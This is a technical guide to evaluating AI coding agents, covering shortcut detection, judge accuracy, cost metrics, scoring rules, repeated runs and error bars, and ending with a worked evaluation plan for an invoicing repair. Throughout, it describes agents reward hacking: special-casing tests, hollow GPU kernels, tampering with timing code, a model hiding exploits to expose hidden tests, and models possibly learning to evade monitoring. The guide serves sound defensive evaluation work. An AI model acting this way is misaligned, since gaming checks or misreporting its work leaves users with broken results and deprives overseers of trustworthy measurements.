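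To check the agent's closing message, a person or a language model first has to split it into separate claims. Many of these, such as which files changed or whether a test ran, are then easy to look up. The evaluator should also look for omissions. A message that lists every edit but doesn't mention that one of them adds a special case for a test would mislead the user, even though it contains no false statement.

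### Measuring the order of the work

Sahoo and colleagues also compute how coherently a run moved through its stages. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formula is

coherence = F / (F + B) × (1 − r / T).

F is the number of forward moves, such as from exploring to editing or from editing to checking, plus the number of moves into bookkeeping. B is the number of backward moves, such as from checking to exploring. T is the number of moves between consecutive steps, including those that stay in the same stage, and r is the number of retries without a meaningful change.

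Suppose an agent explores, edits and checks, finds a mistake, then explores, edits and checks again. It makes four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence is 4/5, or 0.8. A second agent explores, edits once and submits without a check. Its only move is forward, so its coherence is 1. The formula gives the careless agent a higher score because it counts the response to a failed check as a backward move. Sahoo and colleagues combine coherence with other measures, which limits the harm, but an evaluator shouldn't use coherence alone.

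The labels behind the formula are fairly reliable. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps, and at least two thirds of them agreed on 192. The program's labels matched this consensus 93.8% of the time. Most of its errors were on steps where an agent read a file after an edit, which could be either exploring or checking.

The complete score is less reliable. A version that leaves out the outcome ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Comparing each run with the most similar passing run does slightly better, at about 81%, but doesn't explain where the run went wrong. Neither figure measures how well the score identifies poor work among passing runs, because there were no independent judgements of quality to compare it with. This is a reason to report the individual signs even if the evaluator later turns them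 into points.

### How often judges miss a shortcut

Rule-based checks can count edits and retries, but they can't easily identify why an agent did something. Evaluators therefore use language models to analyze trajectories, but can measure the models' errors only on runs where the answer is already known.

Passing runs on impossible tasks meet this condition because every one contains a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review such runs.

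| Passing runs on impossible tasks | Number of runs | Shortcuts detected |
|---|---|---|
| From LiveCodeBench | 193 | 86–89% |
| From SWE-bench, reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,371 | 42–50% |
| From SWE-bench, reviewed by Claude Opus 4 | 2,371 | 57–65% |

The judges did well on short contest problems, as did the best judge in EvilGenie. Changes to a large project are harder to review, partly because an agent can more easily give a plausible excuse for a shortcut, such as compatibility with older code.

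Zhong and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the same judges on 2,850 passing runs from the original, solvable tasks. They read some of the flagged runs and found real cheating in most of them. The share of flagged runs is therefore only an upper limit on the false alarm rate, and an evaluator who assumes that every pass on an ordinary task is honest would overstate that rate.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on a wider range of shortcuts. Their dataset, TRACE, has 517 trajectories: 249 are honest, and the rest contain one or more of 54 types of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

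GPT-5.2 was the best judge, with a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it read several together. The name is misleading because both figures are macro F1 scores, although the paper describes the second as detecting 63% of all hacks. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest trajectories. On a nearly even mix like this one, calling every trajectory honest would score about 33%, and tossing a coin would score about 50%, which is higher than GPT-5.2's score on single trajectories.

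Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of the judges' explanations. Judges often accepted a shortcut because the user in the conversation had accepted it, or because the agent had been open about it. They also tended to dismiss shortcuts as poor engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks. Judges did better when they had several trajectories to compare, particularly when most contained no hacks. An evaluator who has five runs of one task can therefore show the judge all five together. The trajectories are synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to real runs.

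*Shortcutting the Fix* includes a check of its panel of judges on real runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 of Qwen's runs on 100 tasks and agreed with the panel on 87.8% of verdicts about whether the agent attempted a shortcut and 82.3% of verdicts about whether it succeeded. Agreement was lower in the 100 runs with the standard instructions and no internet. The panel reported 30 successful shortcuts there and the researchers 24, but only 12 were the same. Without downloads in the log, both had to decide whether the agent had reproduced code from memory, which is much harder to see.

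The panel may also have undercounted the shortcuts that remained after the researchers added the originality passage. In the 100 reviewed runs with that passage and internet access, the researchers found shortcut attempts in 33 and the panel in 21. The sample favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, but they suggest that the reported maximum of 14.2% is too low. The three judges were also the three models under audit, and majority voting can correct an error made by one model but not one that all three share.

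A judge that depends on written reasoning can't detect a shortcut that the agent never mentions. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a method for such cases, also called TRACE, which measures how much reasoning effort the model needed. Its tests cover maths and coding problems with two types of planted loophole. The idea is promising because a model that already has the answer needs little reasoning to produce it. But an easy problem needs little reasoning too, so low effort is a reason to inspect a run but doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut.

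### From flagged runs to a shortcut rate

CAISI's review combined automatic search with human judgement. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, a language model judge received a rubric with the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, plus a category for anything else. Each category had examples of what to include and exclude. The judge could also mark a solution as unintended. Evaluators could list necessary package queries among the examples to exclude.

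CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that the same reviews can uncover faulty tools, broken tasks and problems with the connection to the model. CAISI also recommends stating clearly in the instructions what agents may and may not do. The judge can then compare the agent's actions with a written rule.

People usually have time to read only the flagged runs, so they remove false alarms but don't find the shortcuts that the judge missed. If the judge detects a share d of shortcuts and wrongly flags a share f of honest runs, the evaluator can estimate the true rate from the share of runs it flags:

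shortcut rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, detects 60% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. The estimated shortcut rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 5.5%. Of the roughly 55 runs with a shortcut, the judge flagged 33 and missed 22. The other 47 flags are false alarms. A person who read all 80 flagged runs and made no mistakes would find only the 33 shortcuts and report a rate of 3.3%.

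The estimate depends heavily on d. With the lowest detection rate from ImpossibleBench, 42%, the same 80 flags imply a shortcut rate of 8.1%, and with the highest, 89%, they imply 3.6%. The evaluator therefore has to measure d and f on tasks like those in the evaluation. The evaluator can measure d on recorded shortcuts and on passing runs from impossible versions of the tasks, and f on honest runs that people have checked. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is also worthwhile because it can reveal types of shortcut missing from the known cases.

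## Measuring efficiency and weighting the parts of a score

Two agents may repair the invoicing program equally well, although one spends 20 cents and the other 20 dollars. A correctness score doesn't measure this difference. An evaluator with reliable verdicts and a full record of each run still has to decide how to measure cost, and whether to combine cost, correctness and trajectory health into one number.

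### What each measure of efficiency rewards

| Measure | What it rewards | What can change it while the agent works the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Short reasoning and little rereading | Models divide text into tokens differently |
| Money | Cheap models | The provider changes its prices |
| Steps | Few actions | The harness lets the agent combine several commands in one step |
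| Elapsed time | Fast models and work done in parallel | The provider's servers are busy |
| Speed of the code produced | Programs that run fast | Other work slows the test machine |

Buyers care about cost in money, but those figures go out of date quickly as prices change. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Evaluators should therefore log input tokens, output tokens and any discounted input tokens separately, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at new prices. They should also check the logging, because Srinivasan (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the costs reported on the same leaderboard differed from standardised estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7.

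Elapsed time is hard to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of machines in parallel, which can trigger providers' limits on requests, so they left time out of their comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that tests AI agents, also omits time because it varies greatly with the provider and the agent's setup. An evaluator who needs to measure elapsed time can run the agents one at a time and record separately how long each waited for the provider.

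The speed of the code an agent writes is a property of the finished work, not of the agent's run. It belongs in the score only if the task asks for fast code. For example, a company that prints 40 invoices a day gains nothing if the program adds up each one in two milliseconds instead of three.

A time limit makes efficiency a pass-or-fail requirement, because an agent that runs out of time fails however good its work was. Bercovich argues that artificially low limits hide useful information, and would prefer graded results that show how quality improves with time. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench tried telling agents how many minutes they had left, but the agents began to act irrationally towards the end. Setting a generous limit and reporting the cost of each run beside its result avoids both problems.

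### Comparing costs where the agents did the same work

Average cost can make the less efficient agent look better. For example, if agent X gives up quickly on hard tasks and agent Y solves them, X may have the lower average cost because it spends little on the tasks it fails.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy tasks | Solves all, at $1.00 each | Solves all, at $0.80 each |
| 10 hard tasks | Solves none, at $0.20 each | Solves all, at $5.00 each |
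| Total spending per solved task | $1.20 | $2.90 |

Agent Y costs less than agent X on every task that both solved, although X looks much cheaper. The evaluator should therefore compare efficiency on the tasks that all agents solved. If agents pass some tasks only sometimes, the comparison should use just the passing runs and give each task equal weight.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, meets this condition unusually well. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A setup error started both models further inside the network than the institute intended, so both might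 have cost more in the planned test. Costs also varied so much between runs that an evaluator with one run per agent could easily have got the order wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50, while its median run took about 15 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test, so it has no cost per success to compare. This shows the main weakness of using only shared successes, which is that one weak agent can shrink the shared set to a few easy tasks, or to none. Comparing agents in pairs helps, but a buyer also needs to know the total cost, including failures. Srinivasan warns that running only a selection of tasks can give a biased estimate of the full benchmark's cost. The table above needs both its last row and the comparison of easy tasks because they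 measure different things.

Some tasks have no point at which they are solved. For these, METR compares what people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent's improvement equals people's. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the horizons of the six models tested ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the $2,500 estimate very uncertain, and an error in it would shift every horizon above $0.

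### When speed is a warning sign

Copying an answer usually takes fewer steps than working it out. If most agents need 30 to 60 steps for the invoicing repair and one submits a perfect patch after three, it may have remembered the maintainers' fix or guessed correctly where the bug was. The evaluator should read the trajectory to judge which is more likely before awarding an efficiency bonus. A practical rule is to flag every passing run that used less than, say, a fifth of the median steps for its task.

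Benchmarks that score the speed of code are especially vulnerable to shortcuts, because a program can run faster by not doing the work. KernelBench times the GPU kernels that agents write as well as checking their output. The kernel that passes the output check by returning 1/n without reading the input also gets an excellent time, since it skips nearly all the computation. On their website, Zhu and colleagues give KernelBench 0 out of 100 for outcome validity, while the other nine benchmarks all score at least 50.

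An agent can also interfere with the timing. A GPU runs commands in the background, so a program can return before the GPU has finished. A timer that stops at that moment measures only how long it took to send the commands. If the agent can change the timing code, it can remove the instruction to wait for the GPU and get almost any measured speed. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of models cheating on its tasks, with scores it called "impossibly high".

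An evaluator can sometimes calculate the minimum time a program needs. A kernel that has to read 8 gigabytes from memory, on a chip that delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second, needs at least 4 milliseconds. If the timer shows 0.1 milliseconds, either the kernel isn't reading all of its input or the timer is wrong. To prevent such results, the evaluator can keep the clock outside the agent's reach, wait for the chip to finish before stopping it, use new inputs for each measurement, and check the output of the timed run.

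In the NanoGPT trial, the apparent training speedups from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out, on closer checking, to be random noise. Alternating between the old and new programs on one machine, with many runs of each, helps to distinguish a 1% improvement from ordinary variation.

### Accuracy against cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. It reported results from five runs of each agent on the 164 problems of HumanEval, plotting accuracy against dollars and, separately, against time. Without such a plot, an agent that makes many attempts at every problem can look better designed when its higher accuracy comes only from spending more.

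The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applied this approach on a larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues combined 9 models with several harnesses and ran them on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. For each benchmark they drew a Pareto frontier, which contains the agents that no other agent beats on both accuracy and cost. They also allowed for splitting tasks between agents. If a user sends 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another, the average accuracy and cost lie on the straight line between the two, so an agent below that line isn't worth choosing.

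The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven, though an agent can get there by being very cheap and not very accurate. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a model set to reason more did the same or worse.

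These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how easily it changes. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one benchmark when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and in three of eight when they counted tokens. Srinivasan reanalysed HAL's records for seven benchmarks and tested each step from one frontier agent to the next. In 27 of 35 steps, the difference in accuracy was too small to rule out chance, so a buyer who pays more to move up one of those steps may not get a more accurate agent.

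Some prominent benchmarks still lack cost data. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacks the detailed records needed to track what each run cost.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose three agents attempt the same set of tasks. The evaluator calculates each agent's efficiency score as E = 1 − C/$10, where C is the agent's average cost on the tasks all three solved and $10 is the budget. The health score, T, combines the signs computed from each log.

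| Agent | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Cost per task | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | $0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.74 | $4.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.70 | $2.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The evaluator can rank the agents by correctness alone, or add the three parts with weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 each for efficiency and health. The evaluator can also multiply correctness by (0.6 + 0.2E + 0.2T), so that efficiency (E) and health (T) count only to the extent that the work is correct.

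| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone, visible tests | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Correctness alone, held-out tests | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 | B |
| Weighted sum, visible tests | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.81 | A |
| Weighted sum, held-out tests | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 | C |
| Correctness as a gate, held-out tests | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | B and C nearly tied |

Agent C's weighted sum with held-out tests is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.76. Its gated score is 0.70 × (0.6 + 0.16 + 0.18) = 0.658, and agent B's is 0.6586.

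Replacing the visible tests with held-out ones affects the ranking more than any other change, moving A from first place to last under the weighted sum. No choice of weights could have corrected a score based on the visible tests. An evaluator should therefore decide how to measure correctness before choosing the weights.

Even with good tests, the weighted sum has a serious fault because it can reward an agent for doing nothing. If the evaluator measures efficiency and health over all runs, an agent that stops at once uses almost no resources and does nothing unhealthy. It therefore scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 without solving a task, while the gated score gives it 0.

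The gate works best when applied to each run separately. Suppose an agent solves one task with an efficiency of 0.4 and immediately abandons another with an efficiency of 1.0, and its health score is 1.0 on both. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.47. Scoring the runs first gives 0.88 for the solved task and 0 for the abandoned one, an average of 0.44. The extra 0.03 comes from the abandoned run's high efficiency, so averaging first rewards the agent for failing quickly. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring each run before averaging, or by measuring efficiency and health only on passing runs.

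Under both rules, whether B or C scores higher depends on the weights. If efficiency and health share the remaining weight equally, B has the higher gated score when the weight of correctness is above about 0.594, and C has the higher score below that. The weight of 0.6 is just above this threshold. Under the weighted sum, C stays ahead until the weight of correctness reaches about 0.76.

The choice of budget can change the ranking just as a weight can. If the evaluator sets the budget at $20 instead of $10, the same costs give efficiencies of 0.975, 0.80 and 0.90 for A, B and C. B then leads on the gated score, 0.69 to 0.67, even though the official weights and the agents' runs are the same. The evaluator should fix the budget and the weights before seeing any results, and report how far each could move before the leader changes.

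The remaining rule is to report the parts separately and show which agents are on the frontier. All three are on it here, because A is the cheapest, B is the most often correct and C is the healthiest. C is also better value than a mixture of the other two, since sending two sevenths of the tasks to A and the rest to B would match C's 0.70 on held-out tests but cost $3.00 per task instead of $2.00. Sometimes one agent is best on every measure, so the choice of weights doesn't change which agent ranks first. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports such a case on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at 75 minutes.

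Even correctness may take more than one number to measure. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues compared agents in a contest based on tests of animal cognition. Two agents had similar success rates at fetching a reward. One reliably fetched large, close rewards but struggled with small or distant ones, while the second agent's failures followed no clear pattern. A user could work around the first agent's limits but not the second's. Burnell and colleagues add that an average depends on the mix of tasks, because adding 1,000 easy trials raises an agent's score without making it more able.

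Separate reporting is the best default for these reasons, even though it doesn't identify an overall winner. If a company needs one number, for example to choose automatically between versions of its own agent, the gated score is much safer than the weighted sum.

### How the treatment of cheating moves a result

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that use a shortcut in the correctness score. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 pass without a shortcut, 20 pass by using one and 30 fail. The success rate is 50% if the shortcut runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% if the evaluator discards them.

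METR saw a far larger effect in June 2026. It measures agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Several people review any runs that look like reward hacking before the scores become final.

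METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
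| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and the last estimate is far beyond that. Because METR has few results without cheating on long tasks, small changes in the data greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would multiply the estimate by more than 20.

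Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent solves tasks without cheating under these conditions. It probably understates ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut can often solve the task without it, as the runs with blocked downloads showed. Counting cheating as success gives a score that reflects both the agent's skill and the benchmark's flaws. Discarding the runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds difficult.

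The standard rule gives the best main figure, and the report should list the figures from the other two rules beside it. When the three figures are far apart, the evaluator should close the shortcuts and run those tasks again, because calculation can't recover the missing honest attempts. METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol partly on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

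METR has since extended its tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Dividing a working week of about 40 hours by GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would not show how much better GPT-6 Astra is, because the tasks differ. METR (2026) found in an earlier revision that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. The comparison also requires both measurements to treat cheating the same way.

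### Whether to grade the process

Terminal-Bench grades only outcomes. Bercovich quotes a rule for its next version that a task can't require the agent to edit a file with a particular program, since another editor would do as well. The only exception is "verification that prevents cheating". Zhu and colleagues advise developers to measure the process as well as the outcome. The two positions are compatible if the process measures don't affect the verdict. They disagree about whether a careless but successful run should get a lower score.

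Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to evaluate more than the outcome. Benchmarks for web agents assign the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number while failing the task. In their logs, agents booked flights with the wrong card. A checker that examines the final state of the booking system could catch the wrong card, but a leaked number may show up only in the trajectory.

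They also found that agents that checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, and that agents that recovered from an error were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to. If checking or recovery helps an agent solve the task, the correctness score already includes the benefit, and extra points for it would count that benefit twice. If it doesn't help, the points would reward an unnecessary step. The figures are also correlations, and easier tasks may be easier both to check and to solve.

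An agent can lose points on a health score because of faults in its environment. In about 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, the agent had met a barrier such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of their benchmarks, nearly all runs, including successful ones, had at least one failed tool call. A rule that deducts points for each failed call would partly measure the quality of the tools.

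The more lasting objection is that agents may learn to raise their health score without doing better work, as Goodhart's law predicts. If developers train an agent on a score that rewards running a test after the last edit, the agent can run one and ignore the result. If the score penalises unsupported claims, the agent can write a closing message that claims almost nothing.

METR raises the same concern about signs of misbehaviour. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. When health scores rise, an evaluator should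 therefore check whether held-out correctness and results on impossible tasks have improved as well.

The most defensible way to use the trajectory is to fail any run with confirmed cheating or serious harm, such as leaking a card number, and to report retries, detours and missing checks separately without scoring them. The meaning of these three varies from task to task, and leaving them out of the score gives developers less reason to train on them. By this standard, the weight of 0.2 for health in the worked example is hard to justify. Without it, the choice between B and C depends only on correctness and cost.

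### Repeated runs

An average over several runs doesn't show how dependable an agent is. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on the variable third, its average would be about 50%, the same as that of an imaginary agent with an even chance on every task.

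| Pattern | Average success rate | Chance of success in all of 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance on every task | 50% | 12.5% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at even chances | 50% | 37.5% |

Success in all of k attempts, often written pass^k, is the figure to report if users need the agent to work every time. It has to come from the results of each task, because the overall average can't distinguish the two patterns. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

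pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. With 4 successes in 6 runs and k = 3, this gives 4/20, or 0.20. The more obvious calculation, (4/6)³, gives 0.30 and is too high on average, because luck in a small number of runs raises the cube more than bad luck lowers it.

METR uses six runs per task. Bercovich recommends batches of five while developing a task, mainly to see what the failures have in common. For example, repeated failures by GPT-5 involved a text editor that it opened and then couldn't operate. Neither five nor six runs are enough to establish very high reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because that would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

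### Error bars for grouped tasks

*AI Agents That Matter* bases its confidence intervals on the spread of scores across five runs per agent. These intervals measure how much the score would vary if the agent attempted the same 164 problems again, but not how the agent would do on other problems of the same kind, which is usually what readers want to know.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks six times each and has the mixed pattern in the table above. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives 50% plus or minus 4 points at 95% confidence. This interval is too narrow, because six runs on a task that the agent always passes provide hardly more information than one. The correct method is to average the runs for each task and calculate the interval from the spread of the 100 averages, which gives plus or minus about 8.3 points. One run per task would give 9.8 points and unlimited runs would give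 8.0, so narrowing the interval much further requires more tasks.

Tasks can also come in groups. If the 100 tasks come from 10 software projects, an agent that understands one project's code may do well on all 10 of its tasks. The evaluator can allow for this with a clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups ( Σ over tasks in the group (x − x̄) )² ]

Here x is the average result on one task, x̄ is the average over all tasks and n is the number of tasks. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a project before the total is squared. If the agent does better than average on all of a project's tasks, the deviations have the same sign, so they add up and the error grows. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel out.

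A correlation of 0.2 between tasks from the same project multiplies the variance by about 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which widens the margin of error from 8.3 to about 14 points. Ten projects are too few to estimate the spread well, so the margin should be wider still, about 16 points. A report could therefore give a margin of 4 points or 16 for the same data. Tasks built from the same template also form groups.

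Agents that attempt the same tasks share much of this variation, so the evaluator should calculate the difference on each task and put the error bar on the average difference, as in the paired test for variants. In the worked example, B leads C by 4 points on held-out tests. With 100 tasks, that lead could easily be due to chance, and the difference of less than 0.001 between their gated scores is no evidence that either agent is better.

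The error in weighted and gated scores has no simple formula, but the evaluator can estimate it by resampling. A program draws 10 projects at random from the original 10, allowing repeats, and recalculates every agent's score on the tasks in those projects. After several thousand repetitions, the evaluator can report how often each agent came first. If B leads in 52% of the draws and C in 48%, the evaluator should report a tie.

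Adding tasks and runs makes an evaluation slower and more expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports a median price of about $800 for running one agent once on a selection of HAL's benchmarks, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation. An evaluator who only wants to choose an agent can save most of this by successive halving, which tries every candidate on a few tasks, drops the worse half and tests the rest on more tasks. In Srinivasan's analysis of SWE-bench records, this method reached its selection target at 6.6% of the cost of running everything, provided the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance.

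## A worked evaluation plan, from claim to report

Suppose a software company wants to know whether an agent "repairs calculation faults in business software it has not seen". An evaluator builds a test of this claim around the invoicing task. The plan, its numbers and its results are illustrative, except for findings credited to a named work.

### The claim and what could imitate it

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they will measure and what they will leave out before they run anything. The guide doesn't fully cover agent evaluations, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

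In this plan, a calculation fault is one that makes a program return a wrong amount when a written rule determines the right one. Business software means programs for invoices, payroll, tax and prices. Software counts as unseen if there is no fix that the model could have trained on or could find during the run. A repair counts if the repaired program returns the right amount for every held-out input. The company will accept the claim if the agent succeeds in more than half of its attempts. The plan does not cover finding unreported faults.

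An agent could pass a careless test of this claim in several other ways:

- storing the visible answers in a lookup table
- recalling a published fix from training
- downloading the fix or finding it in the project's later history
- changing the tests or interfering with the checker
- making a partial repair, which converts each line but rounds it before adding

Cutting off the internet and removing later commits block the downloads, and grading in a clean environment makes changes to the tests useless. The evaluator still needs test cases that expose a lookup table, a recalled fix or a partial repair.

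### The case matrix

The base task is the original repair with visible invoices A, B and C. The held-out combination is the yen invoice with one line in dollars and one in euros. The renamed variant changes file and function names. In the sister task, a payroll program written for this evaluation pays Sunday hours at the weekday rate. The impossible case requires 151.00 for invoice A.

The counterfactual variant adds an unusual tax rule of 10% on only the part of the total above 100.00. A single invoice can then distinguish every suspected shortcut from a general repair. The invoice has three lines of 71.04 dollars, billed in euros at a rate of 0.90, and the correct total is 200.99. A program that rounds each line first returns 201.00, the recalled fix returns 191.81 because it has no tax rule, and the old addition returns 213.12. An agent that defaults to taxing the whole amount gets 210.99.

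Each column below represents an approach that the agent applies from scratch to each changed task. The checker uses unseen inputs in every row except the base task and the impossible case.

| Case | General repair | Lookup table | Recalled fix | Partial repair | Empty submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Held-out combination | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
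| Renamed variant | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Counterfactual tax rule | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Newly written sister task | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Impossible case | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| New invoice entirely in pounds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The evaluator drops the last row because even the empty submission passes it, so it doesn't distinguish between submissions. Invoice C already checks that the agent hasn't broken single-currency invoices. The base task doesn't distinguish them well either, but the evaluator needs it to compare with the other rows.

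The renamed and counterfactual rows have the same verdicts, but they would differ for an agent that remembers the fix and translates it into the new names. That agent would pass the renamed variant and fail the counterfactual one, which changes the tax rule. An agent that also adapts the remembered fix to the new rule would pass both. Only the sister task rules out help from a remembered fix, because it has no fix to remember. The verdict on the claim therefore depends on the sister tasks, and the other rows help to explain it.

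### The checker, the gate and the weights

After each run, the checker copies the program's source files into a clean project and runs it on 40 unseen inputs. The end state is correct if every amount matches exactly, the regression tests pass, and the stored invoices and exchange rates are unchanged. Agents may structure the code as they like and use libraries from an approved list.

The columns of the matrix also provide submissions for the checker's acceptance test. On the base task, the checker must accept both the recalled fix and the general repair, because both programs are correct, and must reject the other three submissions.

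A run passes the gate if its end state is correct and nobody has confirmed a shortcut or serious harm in its trajectory. The claim is only about correctness, so efficiency doesn't affect the verdict. If the company later needs one number to choose between versions of the agent, a passing run scores 0.8 + 0.2E and any other run scores 0. E is the efficiency score for a $10 budget, so a pass that costs $4 scores 0.92. Trajectory health gets no weight, and the evaluator reports its signs separately.

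### How many tasks and runs

The plan has 100 base tasks from public projects, a renamed and a counterfactual variant of each, and 100 sister tasks spread over 50 new programs. The agent attempts each of these 400 tasks three times and each of 60 impossible tasks once. That makes 1,260 runs, which cost $3,780 at $3 per run. The held-out combinations need no extra runs because the checker applies them to the programs from the base tasks.

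One run per task would be too few, because scores vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified under each of 12 sets of conditions. The best and worst runs under the same conditions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

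Whether to add runs or tasks depends on the question. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two agents takes 527 tasks with two runs each, or 132 with eight. The total number of runs is almost the same, so by this calculation extra runs are as good as extra tasks, but it assumes that luck is the only source of differences between the agents. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had 36 tasks with 13 repeats and concludes that only more tasks would have made its tests more sensitive. The company's claim covers software in general, so a wide range of tasks is more valuable than many repeats.

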